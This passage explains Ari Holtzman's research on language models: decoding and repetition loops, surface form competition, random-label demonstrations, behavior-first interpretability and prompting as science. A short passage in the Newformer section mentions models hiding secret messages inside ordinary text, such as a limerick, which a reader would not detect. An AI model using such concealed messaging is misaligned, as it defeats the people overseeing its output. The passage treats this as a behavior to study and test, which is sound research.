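# Ari Holtzman on behavioral and mechanistic understanding of language models

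## Background and Holtzman's early studies of model behavior, 2019–2022

Ari Holtzman is a computer scientist at the University of Chicago who studies large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He argues that researchers should describe what these models do before trying to explain how their internal parts do it. He studied computer science and the philosophy of language at New York University. *Controlling Large Language Models* (2023), UChicago CS's notice for a talk he gave as a doctoral student, also lists a win in the first Amazon Alexa Prize, a 2017 contest for conversational systems. His argument grew out of experiments from his years at the University of Washington, most of which used only the models' inputs, outputs and output probabilities.

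### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, with the probabilities adding up to one. After "The dog chased the", the token "cat" might get 0.5 and "moon" 0.05. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole passage. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model gives high probability to the text in a very large collection, much of it from the web.

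Generating text from a language model requires a decoding method, a rule for choosing each token based on the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities.

Most current language models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, and in each layer components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The numbers the network computes along the way, called activations, change with every text, while its weights stay fixed once training ends. The text a user supplies is called the prompt.

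### Behavioral and mechanistic questions

When a model falls into repeating a phrase, researchers studying its behavior can ask which prompts set off the repetition, how often it happens, and whether the phrase grows more probable each time it recurs. They can answer these questions from prompts and outputs alone. Researchers studying the mechanism need access to the network's internals to find out which attention heads raise the probability of the repeated token and whether the loop would stop without them.

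*Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) examined repetition both in model output and inside the network. Pythia, a family of open research models, was given 16,000 sentence openings, and 82% of them led to repetition under greedy decoding. A second set of prompts already contained the repeated phrase twice, so that the model produced the same loop by copying. One attention head favored the loop after ordinary text but worked against it in the copying case, another contributed only in the copying case, and two contributed in both.

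Different mechanisms can therefore produce the same behavior, which is a reason to study the model's internals. But there were already signs of the difference in the output probabilities. After ordinary text, the model gave the loop high probability from the start, while in the copying case the probability started low and rose.

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's outputs by the causal workings of its internal parts, but the term is also used more loosely. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish four uses, two technical and two cultural. The narrow technical use requires a causal claim about what happens between input and output, while the broad one covers any description of a model's internals. The narrow cultural use refers to work from the community that adopted the label, and the broad one refers to all interpretability research.

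Saphra and Wiegreffe illustrate the narrow definition with induction heads, attention components that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. Given "ABABA", such a head finds an earlier "A", attends to the token after it and helps the model predict "B". The narrow definition excludes tests that use only inputs and outputs, and studies that only correlate activations with outputs. Even Mahaut and Franzon's head comparison fits the broad technical definition better, since they measured each head's contribution without altering the head to see what changed.

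### Likely text and repetitive text

Holtzman's best-known early result concerns the same loops. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that searching for the likeliest continuation produces poor open-ended writing, even though one would expect a good model to give its highest probabilities to good text. They gave GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with about 762 million parameters, the openings of web documents and generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended in a phrase that occurred at least three times in a row.

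| Source of the text | Repetitive passages | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Pure sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Top-k sampling, k = 640 | 0.28% | 13.82 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |

Beam search keeps several candidate continuations at once and returns the most probable one. Top-k sampling draws each token from only the k most likely tokens. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is for the model. A perplexity of 12 is equivalent to a choice among 12 equally likely tokens at each step. Human text is far less predictable than the text that greedy decoding or beam search produced.

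Natural text was on average much less probable, token by token, than the text beam search found, which suggests that the search had not simply missed better text that was also more probable. Holtzman and colleagues also found that the probability of a phrase such as "I don't know" rises with each repetition, and that the same holds for most phrases, even randomly chosen ones, so a loop reinforces itself once it starts. They conjectured that people avoid stating the obvious, so human writing is never the most predictable writing, and that larger models with the same training objective would probably not fix the problem.

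Pure sampling fails in a different way. Tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens each get a tiny probability, but together they get too much, and sooner or later the sampler draws one and the text drifts into nonsense. Nucleus sampling cuts off this tail at every step:

1. Sort the tokens from most to least probable.
2. Add up their probabilities from the top until the total reaches a chosen threshold p.
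3. Discard all other tokens and divide each remaining probability by the total.
4. Draw the next token from what is left.

If a model with a four-token vocabulary assigns 0.5 to "cat", 0.3 to "ball", 0.15 to "car" and 0.05 to "moon", and p is 0.9, nucleus sampling keeps the first three tokens, because their probabilities add up to 0.95, and drops "moon". Dividing the three probabilities by 0.95 so that they sum to 1 gives "cat" about 0.526, "ball" about 0.316 and "car" about 0.158. If the model had assigned 0.92 to "cat", nucleus sampling would have kept only that token. Top-k sampling with k = 3 would keep three tokens in both cases, regardless of their probabilities.

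Nucleus sampling scored 0.97 on a measure that combines human ratings with the model's own probabilities, compared with 0.94 for top-k sampling with k = 640 and 0.67 for pure sampling. Methods that give most tokens zero probability scored near zero on this measure until Holtzman and colleagues blended in a tenth of the original distribution. The evidence against maximizing probability is much stronger than the evidence for nucleus sampling in particular, which only slightly outscored top-k with a large k. Its use still spread, and by 2023 OpenAI's GPT-3 service offered it, according to UChicago CS.

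In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) gave the first explanation of why cutting off the tail of low-probability tokens works so well. They proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability. They also showed that a method without a fixed threshold can do better when the output stays close to greedy decoding.

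The loops have returned in reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave competition mathematics problems to several open models and found that all of them looped at low temperature. (Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the most likely tokens; at zero, decoding is greedy.) Larger models looped less but did not stop looping, which is consistent with the 2019 conjecture. A model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, and one with 32 billion from the same family looped in 37%.

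Pipis and colleagues compared a small "student" model with the larger "teacher" whose outputs it had learned from. The student looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for the teacher. A student that had learned the teacher's probabilities perfectly could not loop so much more often, so they name errors in learning as a key cause. They call higher temperature a stopgap because it removes most loops but leaves responses longer than necessary. This stopgap is in general use, and *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that providers recommend temperatures of 0.6 to 1.

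Researchers still disagree about whether language models repeat themselves because of repetition in the training data or because of copying circuits in the trained network. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared models of similar size with the same training data and found that some settled on a single self-repeating token while others did not. Data and size alone therefore do not explain the difference, at least in a test that gave the models only two tokens of context.

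### Synonyms that split the probability

Probability also misleads in multiple-choice tests. Researchers commonly took the option to which a model assigned the highest probability as its answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water, with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may well assign most of its probability to "Bathtub" or "A bathtub", which express the right idea but are not on the list. Because all strings compete for the same total probability, little is left for the correct option, "Whirlpool bath", and "Puddle" can score higher.

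Their correction divides the probability of an answer after the question by its probability after a short generic lead-in, such as "the answer is:". The resulting score, which they called domain conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI_DC), measures how much the question raises the answer's probability, so answers with rare words are no longer penalized for their rarity. They tested it on 16 datasets with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. At each size, it had the best or joint best result on between 62.5% and 87% of the datasets. With the largest GPT-3, accuracy on the science test OpenBookQA rose from 33.2% under plain probability to 58.0%. PMI_DC did not consistently beat the other scoring methods on three datasets, including HellaSwag, where the wrong options are often odd in themselves and how well they match the question matters less.

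To check the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions in one dataset. They measured how probable "the bar closed" was after "it was crowded" and after "it was 3 AM", instead of comparing the probabilities of the two reasons. Every option was then scored on the same string, so synonyms could not take probability from one another. In the original format, rewording "3 AM" as "3:30AM" lowered the answer's log-probability from about −16 to −20; in the reversed format, both wordings gave about −12.

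They concluded that competition between wordings was the main cause of the poor scores. Their accuracy figures support this less firmly than the example does. Reversing the questions improved the accuracy of plain probability for four of the eight model sizes, left it unchanged for one and slightly reduced it for three, including the largest, where it fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. Less natural phrasing in the reversed questions may partly explain these mixed results.

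Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found a way to bound the effect of competition between synonyms. If the top option has probability 0.55 and the runner-up 0.35, the top option would still rank first even if the remaining 0.1 all belonged to synonyms of the runner-up. When they listed the options in the prompt and added two worked examples, competition could have changed at most 5% of the predictions of models trained to follow instructions. For models that benefit from seeing the options, PMI_DC then generally lowered accuracy. It still helped when the prompt left the options out. Holtzman described the competition in 2021 using prompts of this kind, which have since become less common.

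### Random labels in the prompt

Holtzman co-wrote a study with Sewon Min and others on in-context learning, a model's ability to do a new task from a few worked examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. These examples are called demonstrations. One might pair a film review with the label "positive". It seems natural to suppose that the model learns the task from these pairings.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of replacing the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones. They used 26 datasets, normally with 16 demonstrations per prompt, and six language models in two modes each, which they counted as twelve models. Accuracy, or a related score for classification, fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

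Other changes to the demonstrations hurt performance more. When random English words replaced the real set of labels, models that predict the label directly lost 5 to 16 points. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and demonstrations that did not pair each input with a label were little or no better than none. Min and colleagues inferred that the models had largely learned the tasks in training, for instance that a favorable review goes with the word "positive", and that demonstrations mainly show what labels, kind of text and format to expect.

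The averages hid differences between datasets. In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, Junyeob Kim and colleagues (2022) looked at 17 classification datasets one at a time and found that wrong labels hardly affected performance on some but strongly affected it on others. On a hate speech dataset, the model GPT-J did as much as 80 percentage points worse with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones. Entirely wrong labels are a harsher test than random labels, some of which are right by chance, but the result is hard to reconcile with a model that ignores how inputs and labels are paired.

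Model size matters too. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) reversed every label and scored the answers against the true ones, so a model that followed its demonstrations would do worse than guessing. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models changed little, and the original GPT-3 models never dropped clearly below chance. This agrees with the 2022 result, since GPT-3 was the largest model in that study. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that reversed labels usually hurt performance significantly in the later LLaMa and Falcon models. The 2022 finding is best read as describing certain models on certain tasks. A purely behavioral regularity may not hold for the next generation of models, which makes it difficult to build a science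 on such regularities.

### The 2023 dissertation

Holtzman's doctoral dissertation, *Interpretation Errors* (2023), combined the work on repetition and on competing wordings with an earlier project on text generation. It does not include the study of random labels. Holtzman starts from the premise that language models were not designed "for a specific purpose". Engineers train them on a very general objective, such as predicting the next word, and find out afterwards what they are good for. An interpretation error, in his sense, is a wrong assumption about what a model's behavior optimizes. People took high probability as a sign of good prose or a correct answer, when it meant only that a string was likely to occur.

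Holtzman compares the study of language models to astronomy and meteorology, where researchers have to discover what is already there. Machine learning researchers used to explain a model by training many variants of it, each with one feature changed. Large models had become too expensive for that, which is part of the reason for his comparison.

Holtzman also writes that models already do "what we trained them to do quite well" and that the misunderstanding often lies with their users. This fits the multiple-choice results better than it fits the repetition loops. His introduction lists repetition among the signs that models misrepresent their training data, and the gap Pipis and colleagues measured between student and teacher also suggests faulty learning. In his conclusion, he concedes that the field has no systematic way to discover and categorize such behaviors. The dissertation's last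 substantive chapter, which he had also circulated as a paper with Peter West and Luke Zettlemoyer, makes a first proposal for one.

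## The 2023 argument that description should come before mechanism

In *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023) propose sorting a model's outputs into named regularities, such as copying or looping, before searching for the parts of the model that produce them. They support the proposal with thought experiments and other researchers' findings, and report no measurements of their own. The text of the 2025 journal version is nearly the same.

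### The Newformer

The paper opens with a hypothetical in which an industry lab releases the "Newformer", a model that beats every transformer on the vast majority of standard benchmark tests. Other labs confirm the results. The Newformer has no attention heads, and some of its components are non-differentiable, so researchers cannot use calculus to work out how a small change in them affects the output. Its training data is public, but no lab, including the one that built it, can afford to train it again. Smaller versions lack its performance and interesting behaviors.

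Each of these conditions rules out a way of studying the model. Tools that read attention patterns can't be used because there are no such patterns, and methods that depend on gradients fail at the non-differentiable parts. Researchers cannot train variants to see which ingredient matters, and they would learn little about the large model from a small version. Cost was a real barrier, since three years after GPT-3, training a model of that level still took about half a million dollars of computing, more than most labs could pay.

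The remaining option is to prompt the Newformer and study what it produces. Holtzman and colleagues would ask whether it repeats phrases more often than its training data does, whether it needs fewer demonstrations than a transformer to learn a task in context, and whether it copies its input when asked to paraphrase. They also cite a 2017 study in which Belinkov and Bisk found that machine translation systems handled misspelled text badly. Anyone can run the same test on any model that accepts text.

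The Newformer has a precedent. Before transformers, the leading neural language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time while keeping a running memory. Researchers had learned to plot the "gates" that control this memory. Transformers don't have these gates, so the method could not be used on them, and the field moved on without a theory of how the older models had worked.

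Behavioral tests can still be run after such a change, but their earlier results may no longer hold, as the later work on random labels showed. Holtzman and colleagues consider whether categories such as copying could become obsolete too. They think this very unlikely because developers train models to imitate human material, so any successor should show patterns that people recognize.

That answer does not cover regularities with no human counterpart, which Holtzman and colleagues clearly expect to exist. Translation models sometimes return an empty translation, which nothing in the training data seems to explain. Nonsense words appeared to make the image generator DALL·E 2 produce particular kinds of picture. Holtzman and colleagues think people are well placed to find such oddities, because the outputs are human media and readers quickly sense when a text is almost right. An empty translation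 is easy to spot, but they also imagine a model that can hide secret messages in its text while doing another task. A reader who did not know about the code would see only an ordinary limerick. Human categories are a reasonable place to start a catalog of behavior, but they may not cover all of it.

### What benchmarks miss

Researchers who had only benchmark scores would know that the Newformer was better than a transformer, but not what it did differently. Holtzman and colleagues argue that benchmarks cannot discover a behavior nobody has noticed yet. For example, people found by looking at GPT-2's output that it would summarize an article if they typed "TL;DR" (web shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after it. They tested the pattern on benchmarks afterwards.

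The other claim is that scores cannot characterize a behavior. To summarize a text, a model has to copy names it has not seen before, but its summarization score does not show whether it copied them. Some scores also reward mistakes. Image-captioning systems could score higher by mentioning objects missing from the picture, because their phrasing then came closer to the reference captions. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, systems did well when given only one of the two sentences.

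Chang and Bergen (2024), in *Language Model Behavior*, reviewed more than 250 behavioral studies of English language models. They report that performance on broad benchmarks is fairly consistent for a given model size and architecture, but responses to specific inputs are not. Slight changes in wording can lead to false, offensive or plagiarized text. This supports the second claim, since a steady average can hide the variation users encounter.

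The first claim is too strong. Holtzman and colleagues acknowledge that a gap between two similar benchmarks is a useful hint about where to look, and benchmarks have produced surprising results. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) cite results on three-digit addition in which models with 6 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80% respectively. The test revealed an ability that the smaller models lacked. The distinction between performance and behavior is still useful here, because the scores don't show how the largest model adds.

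Holtzman and colleagues would keep benchmarks for comparing results between labs and use behaviors to design new ones. If a model can hide messages, testers can combine that ability with existing tasks, such as by asking for a hidden word in a limerick or a computer program. The paper's examples of both were made with GPT-4, though with a good deal of human selection.

### Behavior as a rule that saves information

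In the paper's formal definition, a behavior is a partial explanation, meaning a rule that predicts some feature of the output from the input. A model M turns an input from a set X and some randomness R into an output from a set Y. A behavior B maps the same inputs to a set of features F. A feature could be whether the text will end in a repetition loop, or the probability that a generated picture contains a dog.

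A behavior explains more the more uncertainty about the output it removes. Entropy, written H, measures this uncertainty in bits: one bit for two equally likely outputs, two bits for four. The value of a behavior is its mutual information with the output, abbreviated here as

I(M; B) = H(M) − H(M | B)

The first term is the uncertainty before the rule predicts anything, and the second is the uncertainty left afterwards. Both depend on the inputs under study. For ordinary questions, a rule can draw on what people know about language. If every possible string is equally likely, most inputs are gibberish, and the rule must predict the model's response to them. Holtzman and colleagues call this uniform distribution the "mechanistic distribution" because it is closer to the goal of fully reverse engineering a network.

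Since a long enough list of special cases could predict almost anything, the authors also charge for length. They look for the behavior that minimizes

|C(B)| + α · H(M | B)

Here |C(B)| is the number of bits needed to write down the rule, and α sets the weight of the remaining uncertainty. They suggest a larger α when there are many outputs to predict, because the rule is written down only once but the saving recurs with each output.

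Suppose half of a set of prompts concern winter and half concern summer, and a model answers "snow", "fog", "sun" and "rain" equally often. Each answer then has 2 bits of uncertainty. Someone notices that the model always answers winter prompts with "snow" or "fog" and summer prompts with "sun" or "rain". This rule halves the options for each prompt, so 1 bit remains. Suppose the rule takes 20 bits to write down.

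| Explanation | Length in bits | Remaining uncertainty | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 2 bits | 2α |
| Season rule | 20 | 1 bit | 20 + α |
| Copy of a model the size of GPT-2 Large | about 12 billion | 0 bits | about 12 billion |

The season rule is better than no rule when 20 + α is less than 2α, which happens when α is greater than 20. At α = 10, the total is 30 with the rule and 20 without it. At α = 50, the total is 70 with the rule and 100 without it.

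The last row assumes that the model always gives the same output to the same input, as it does under greedy decoding. A copy of the model then predicts every output but doesn't help anyone understand the model. Holtzman and colleagues call this a degenerate behavior. The penalty for length lowers the copy's score greatly (762 million weights at 16 bits each come to about 12 billion bits), but it does not rule the copy out. With α above roughly 12 billion, the copy scores best even in this small example. Holtzman and colleagues therefore also want behaviors to point to predictable regularities and suggest new hypotheses, which the formula does not measure.

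The formula also gives too little weight to rare events. A rule that perfectly predicted a dangerous reply occurring once in a million outputs would save only about 0.00002 bits per output, far less than a rule about the language of the reply. The definition lets researchers choose the inputs, so they could avoid this problem by choosing ones that make the dangerous reply common. But then what counts as a good explanation depends largely on that choice.

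Holtzman and colleagues do not measure any real model this way. They also do not choose a code for writing rules, and without one a rule in plain English has no definite length. They say readers can follow the argument without the formalism. The practical part of the argument is the metamodel, a simpler model that predicts some aspect of another model's behavior. A good metamodel would stay accurate in different contexts, so people could tell in advance where the larger model will be useful and where it will fail.

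### Copying and the discovery of induction heads

The paper's running example of description guiding mechanism is copying. According to the paper, Al-Rfou, Choe and colleagues observed in *Character-Level Language Modeling with Deeper Self-Attention* (2018) that transformers copy from their context. This observation helped researchers discover copying heads, and the study of those heads led to induction heads.

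The people who found induction heads describe finding them by a different route. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied toy attention-only transformers with at most two layers. They multiplied out the weights into tables that show which earlier tokens a head attends to and which next tokens it then makes more likely. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads copied to a significant degree. In a two-layer model, they singled out some second-layer heads for drawing on a first-layer head more than chance would predict, then worked out what those heads did. The paper's list of contributions credits Chris Olah with the discovery.

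Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI* (2022) illustrates the mechanism with a sentence like "Doctor Gigamuru went to the store because Doctor". A one-layer model can supply a familiar name such as "Smith", which it has learned to associate with "Doctor", but it has no such association for an invented name. In a two-layer model, a first-layer head marks each word with the word before it. The induction head then looks for a word marked "Doctor", finds "Gigamuru" and copies it.

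Researchers had already noticed in-context learning in GPT-2 and GPT-3 when Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, asked whether induction heads were responsible for it. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which requires only output probabilities. Across 34 transformers, this ability rose sharply early in training, at the same point where induction heads formed. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational.

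Reading weights was much harder in large models, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads in those models by whether a head continues repeated sequences of random tokens. This is a component's behavior, so observing it requires access to the network's internals. It still fits Holtzman's argument better than the original discovery does, because knowing what to look for helps more in a model with hundreds of heads than in a two-layer model, which is small enough to search without that knowledge.

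Researchers have sometimes discovered a behavior by studying the mechanism first. By examining the weights of a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found that one attention head could not raise the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" without also raising that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They remark that such behavior can seem incomprehensible from the outside.

Neel Nanda, a co-author of both papers on induction heads, has also worked in the order Holtzman recommends. In an interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, he describes starting from a known puzzle called grokking, in which a small network memorizes its training examples and much later suddenly begins to solve new ones. Nanda trained a one-layer transformer to do this with modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. He found that it added using trigonometric identities,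 and that the general method had been forming gradually before the sudden improvement.

Work on internals can also show that a behavioral category is too coarse. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes heads that suppress copying, for instance by keeping a model from completing "All's fair in love and" with "love". The output shows only that the model did not copy. The word "copying" also covers more than one operation. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) uses it for the smallest circuit that induction heads need, in which a first-layer head passes each token's identity to the next position, a step that can't be seen in the output.

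Holtzman and colleagues recommend beginning with behavior, but do not claim that one must always do so. They compare studying a network's internals without a behavioral guide to doing organic chemistry without any knowledge of biology, which is possible but leaves a huge space to search. The case of DALL·E 2's nonsense words supports them, because it is hard to know what to look for inside the model until someone has established which words have an effect, and how reliably. The history of induction heads shows that starting with behavior is often useful but not necessary.

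### A disputed defect

The second illustration shows the risk of studying internals without reference to behavior. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. In large models these arrows tend to crowd into a few directions instead of spreading out evenly, a property called anisotropy. Several research groups thought this was a defect that wasted most of the space, and tried to correct it.

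Holtzman and colleagues cite later work that casts doubt on this diagnosis, with findings that anisotropy may not limit what a model can express, may come from the transformer architecture, and may even help. Elhage and colleagues saw a related pattern in their own models, where embeddings took up a small fraction of the available dimensions. They interpreted this as harmless because it leaves the other dimensions free for later layers to store information in.

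The example shows that researchers need some way to measure outputs, because an odd internal structure such as anisotropy is a defect only if it makes the outputs worse. But they wouldn't need a catalog of behaviors for this, since an ordinary benchmark could show whether correcting the anisotropy helps.

### Emergence

Holtzman and colleagues call generative models complex systems because they show emergent behavior, meaning behavior of the whole system that is hard to predict from the dynamics of its parts. Waves, for example, are hard to predict from the properties of a single water molecule. Similarly, someone can compute how one artificial neuron will respond to a given input without foreseeing that the network will copy text from its input. Developers once gave recurrent networks a special component for copying, but in transformers the ability appeared as a side effect of a design meant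 to make training more efficient.

On this definition, whether a behavior is emergent depends on how much people know about it. Copying in a two-layer transformer was emergent until researchers worked out how the attention heads produce it, and arguably stopped being emergent then, although the model had not changed.

Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, require more than surprise or a sudden jump in test scores. They say the system must have reorganized so that a few large-scale variables predict what it does and the microscopic details no longer matter. For example, engineers can describe a flowing liquid by its total mass and pressure without tracking molecules. Signs of this reorganization include a compressed internal representation that the model uses, a small set of new building blocks for encoding data, and skills that carry over from one task to different ones.

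Krakauer and colleagues add that language models need closer inspection than liquids do. Water molecules are simple and alike, so complex patterns in water must come from their interactions. Training adjusts every weight in a language model individually, using vast amounts of human text, so a complex output may simply reflect a complex input. They therefore hold that outputs alone cannot establish emergence. They are cautious even about a transformer that was trained only on moves from the board game Othello and formed an internal picture of the board, because they see only weak evidence that it used this picture to choose legal moves.

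The 2023 paper does not answer this stricter standard and says only that its own definition is simpler than those in use. Under that standard, a researcher would have to study a model's internal mechanism before calling copying emergent. But the advice to describe behavior first does not depend on the label, because a regularity in the outputs is worth recording whether or not it qualifies as emergent.

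### The easiest complex system to study

Holtzman and colleagues argue that generative models are far easier to explain than complex systems such as brains and economies, which have long resisted explanation. Researchers can save the complete state of a network at every step of a computation, and they know exactly how each state leads to the next, because the network is a program. They can repeat an experiment exactly. They can also alter a few weights, see what happens, and go back to the original, which nobody can do with a human brain. Holtzman and colleagues add that models have no observer effects, and that many models produce only text or images that people can understand.

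Most of these advantages disappear when a company offers its model only through an online service. Researchers then cannot save the model's state or check what an alteration did. The model may also change between experiments, because companies often correct unwanted behavior without announcing it, sometimes after a researcher points the behavior out. Even a black-box study, which does not use the weights directly, needs the model to stay the same, and keeping a copy is the surest way to ensure that.

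Holtzman and colleagues therefore consider open models necessary for their program but not sufficient. If every lab released all its models tomorrow, they write, researchers still could not explain how ChatGPT writes a short story, because nobody can explain how anyone writes one. In 2023 they judged that open models were often only a year or two behind proprietary ones, and they expected cataloging the behavior of the open models already released to take decades.

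## The 2025 defense of prompting and its comparison with mechanistic interpretability

Two years after the Newformer paper, Holtzman returned to the subject with Chenhao Tan, another computer scientist at the University of Chicago. Describing a model's behavior depends on prompting it. In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) argue that prompting can be a behavioral science, though many machine learning researchers regard it as a collection of tricks. They also argue that prompting has taught researchers more about language models than work on the models' internals has. Like the 2023 paper, theirs is a position paper with no new measurements.

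### Prompt science and prompt engineering

Prompt engineering is the search for the wording that gives the best results for one model, task and dataset, often by brute force and without trying to understand why that wording works. Prompt science uses a model's inputs to discover and confirm regularities in its outputs, including the output probabilities. For example, trying 200 phrasings and keeping the highest-scoring one is engineering, while claiming that adding "let's think step by step" raises accuracy on mathematics tests is science, because the claim could be false.

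Holtzman and Tan divide prompt science into two activities. In exploratory prompting, researchers try new prompts to find behavior nobody has described. In prompting studies, they vary a prompt systematically to confirm a hypothesis, as in the 2022 experiments with random labels. Holtzman and Tan most value discoveries of behavior that seemed unlikely beforehand, because earlier models could not produce it, but that people can predict and rely on afterwards.

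They trace prompting's poor reputation partly to early findings that small changes in a prompt can drastically change the results, and partly to a research culture that rewards new algorithms and training methods. They also complain that researchers rename prompting methods once the methods succeed, as when reasoning step by step became "inference-time compute".

### Shift ciphers

Their example of exploration followed by controlled study begins with *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), in which Bubeck and colleagues tried out prompts on an early version of GPT-4 and found that it could write stories with hidden messages and program a small 3D game. The controlled study is *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), in which McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 eleven tasks, most of which a simple procedure can solve.

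One task was the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". A person who can decode a shift of 13 can also decode a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

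People often use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers and puzzle hints online. McCoy and colleagues estimated that it is more than 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12, and about 60 times as common as a shift of 2. Both models also decoded the shift of 2 much less accurately than rot-13. The researchers had predicted this from the way developers train language models, since a model should do better on the version of a task it has seen more often, even if the rarer version is no harder.

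They also predicted that a model would do better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text. By Bayes' rule, the best output for a given input is the one that maximizes

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second how probable that answer is as ordinary text. Only one answer fits a shift cipher, so the second factor should make no difference. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly also gives some weight to wrong answers. Suppose it gives the right answer a fit of 0.9, but that answer is an odd sentence with a prior probability of one in a million. It gives a wrong answer a fit of only 0.001, but that answer is an ordinary sentence with a prior probability of one in a thousand. The products are 0.0000009 and 0.000001, so the wrong answer scores higher. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the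 model's errors should follow this pattern, not that the model carries out the calculation.

To test the prediction, they took 100 ordinary sentences from a news site. They made improbable versions by replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length and then shuffling the order.

| GPT-4's task | Condition predicted to be easier | Condition predicted to be harder |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | Probable answer: 51% | Improbable answer: 13% |
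| Encode in rot-13 | Probable input: 21% | Improbable input: 11% |
| Reverse the order of words | Probable answer: 97% | Improbable answer: 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Common variant: 42% | Rare variant: 23% |

Poor spelling does not explain the errors. GPT-4 reads tokens instead of letters, but it spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words correctly.

Holtzman and Tan say the study showed that the model could decode a shift cipher but had trouble encoding it. That is true of ordinary sentences, where GPT-4 got 51% right when decoding and 21% when encoding. For improbable sentences the gap almost disappears, because GPT-4 did badly at both tasks. The study also didn't retest the hidden messages or the 3D game, so it casts more doubt on the general impression *Sparks* gave than on those two findings.

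*Embers* used plain prompts, so its results may not hold for better ones. McCoy and colleagues allowed for this by claiming only that some cases are harder than others, not that a model cannot do them. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) covers shift ciphers with all 25 possible shifts. GPT-4 scored zero on most of them with a standard prompt, but averaged 32% when the prompt led it to write out its steps. The study also fitted a simple statistical model to GPT-4's results on 100 words and tested it on 50 others. This statistical model is a small metamodel in Holtzman's sense. Ciphers remained difficult after GPT-4. *Rashid* (2026) cites tests from 2025 in which models that had the rules of simple shift ciphers still could not reason consistently in the coded text, though this is harder than decoding a sentence.

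### Levels of analysis and modular addition

Holtzman and Tan compare prompting with mechanistic interpretability using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. The computational level concerns what a system does and why, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and processes it uses to do it, and the implementation level concerns what physically carries out those processes. In the cipher case, a computational question is why the model handles a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12, and the training text supplies an answer. An algorithmic question is whether the model counts along the alphabet or recalls memorized letter pairs. At the implementation level, a researcher would look for the weights and attention heads responsible.

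In their view, prompting is strongest at the computational level and mechanistic interpretability at the implementation level, and both can contribute to the algorithmic level. Their main example of mechanistic success is Neel Nanda's modular-addition network, which computes the remainder when a + b is divided by p.

The network turns each number into an angle by multiplying it by w = 2πk/p, where the whole number k sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. It can then combine the sines and cosines of the two angles:

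cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

A similar identity gives the sine. The network can use both values to score each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

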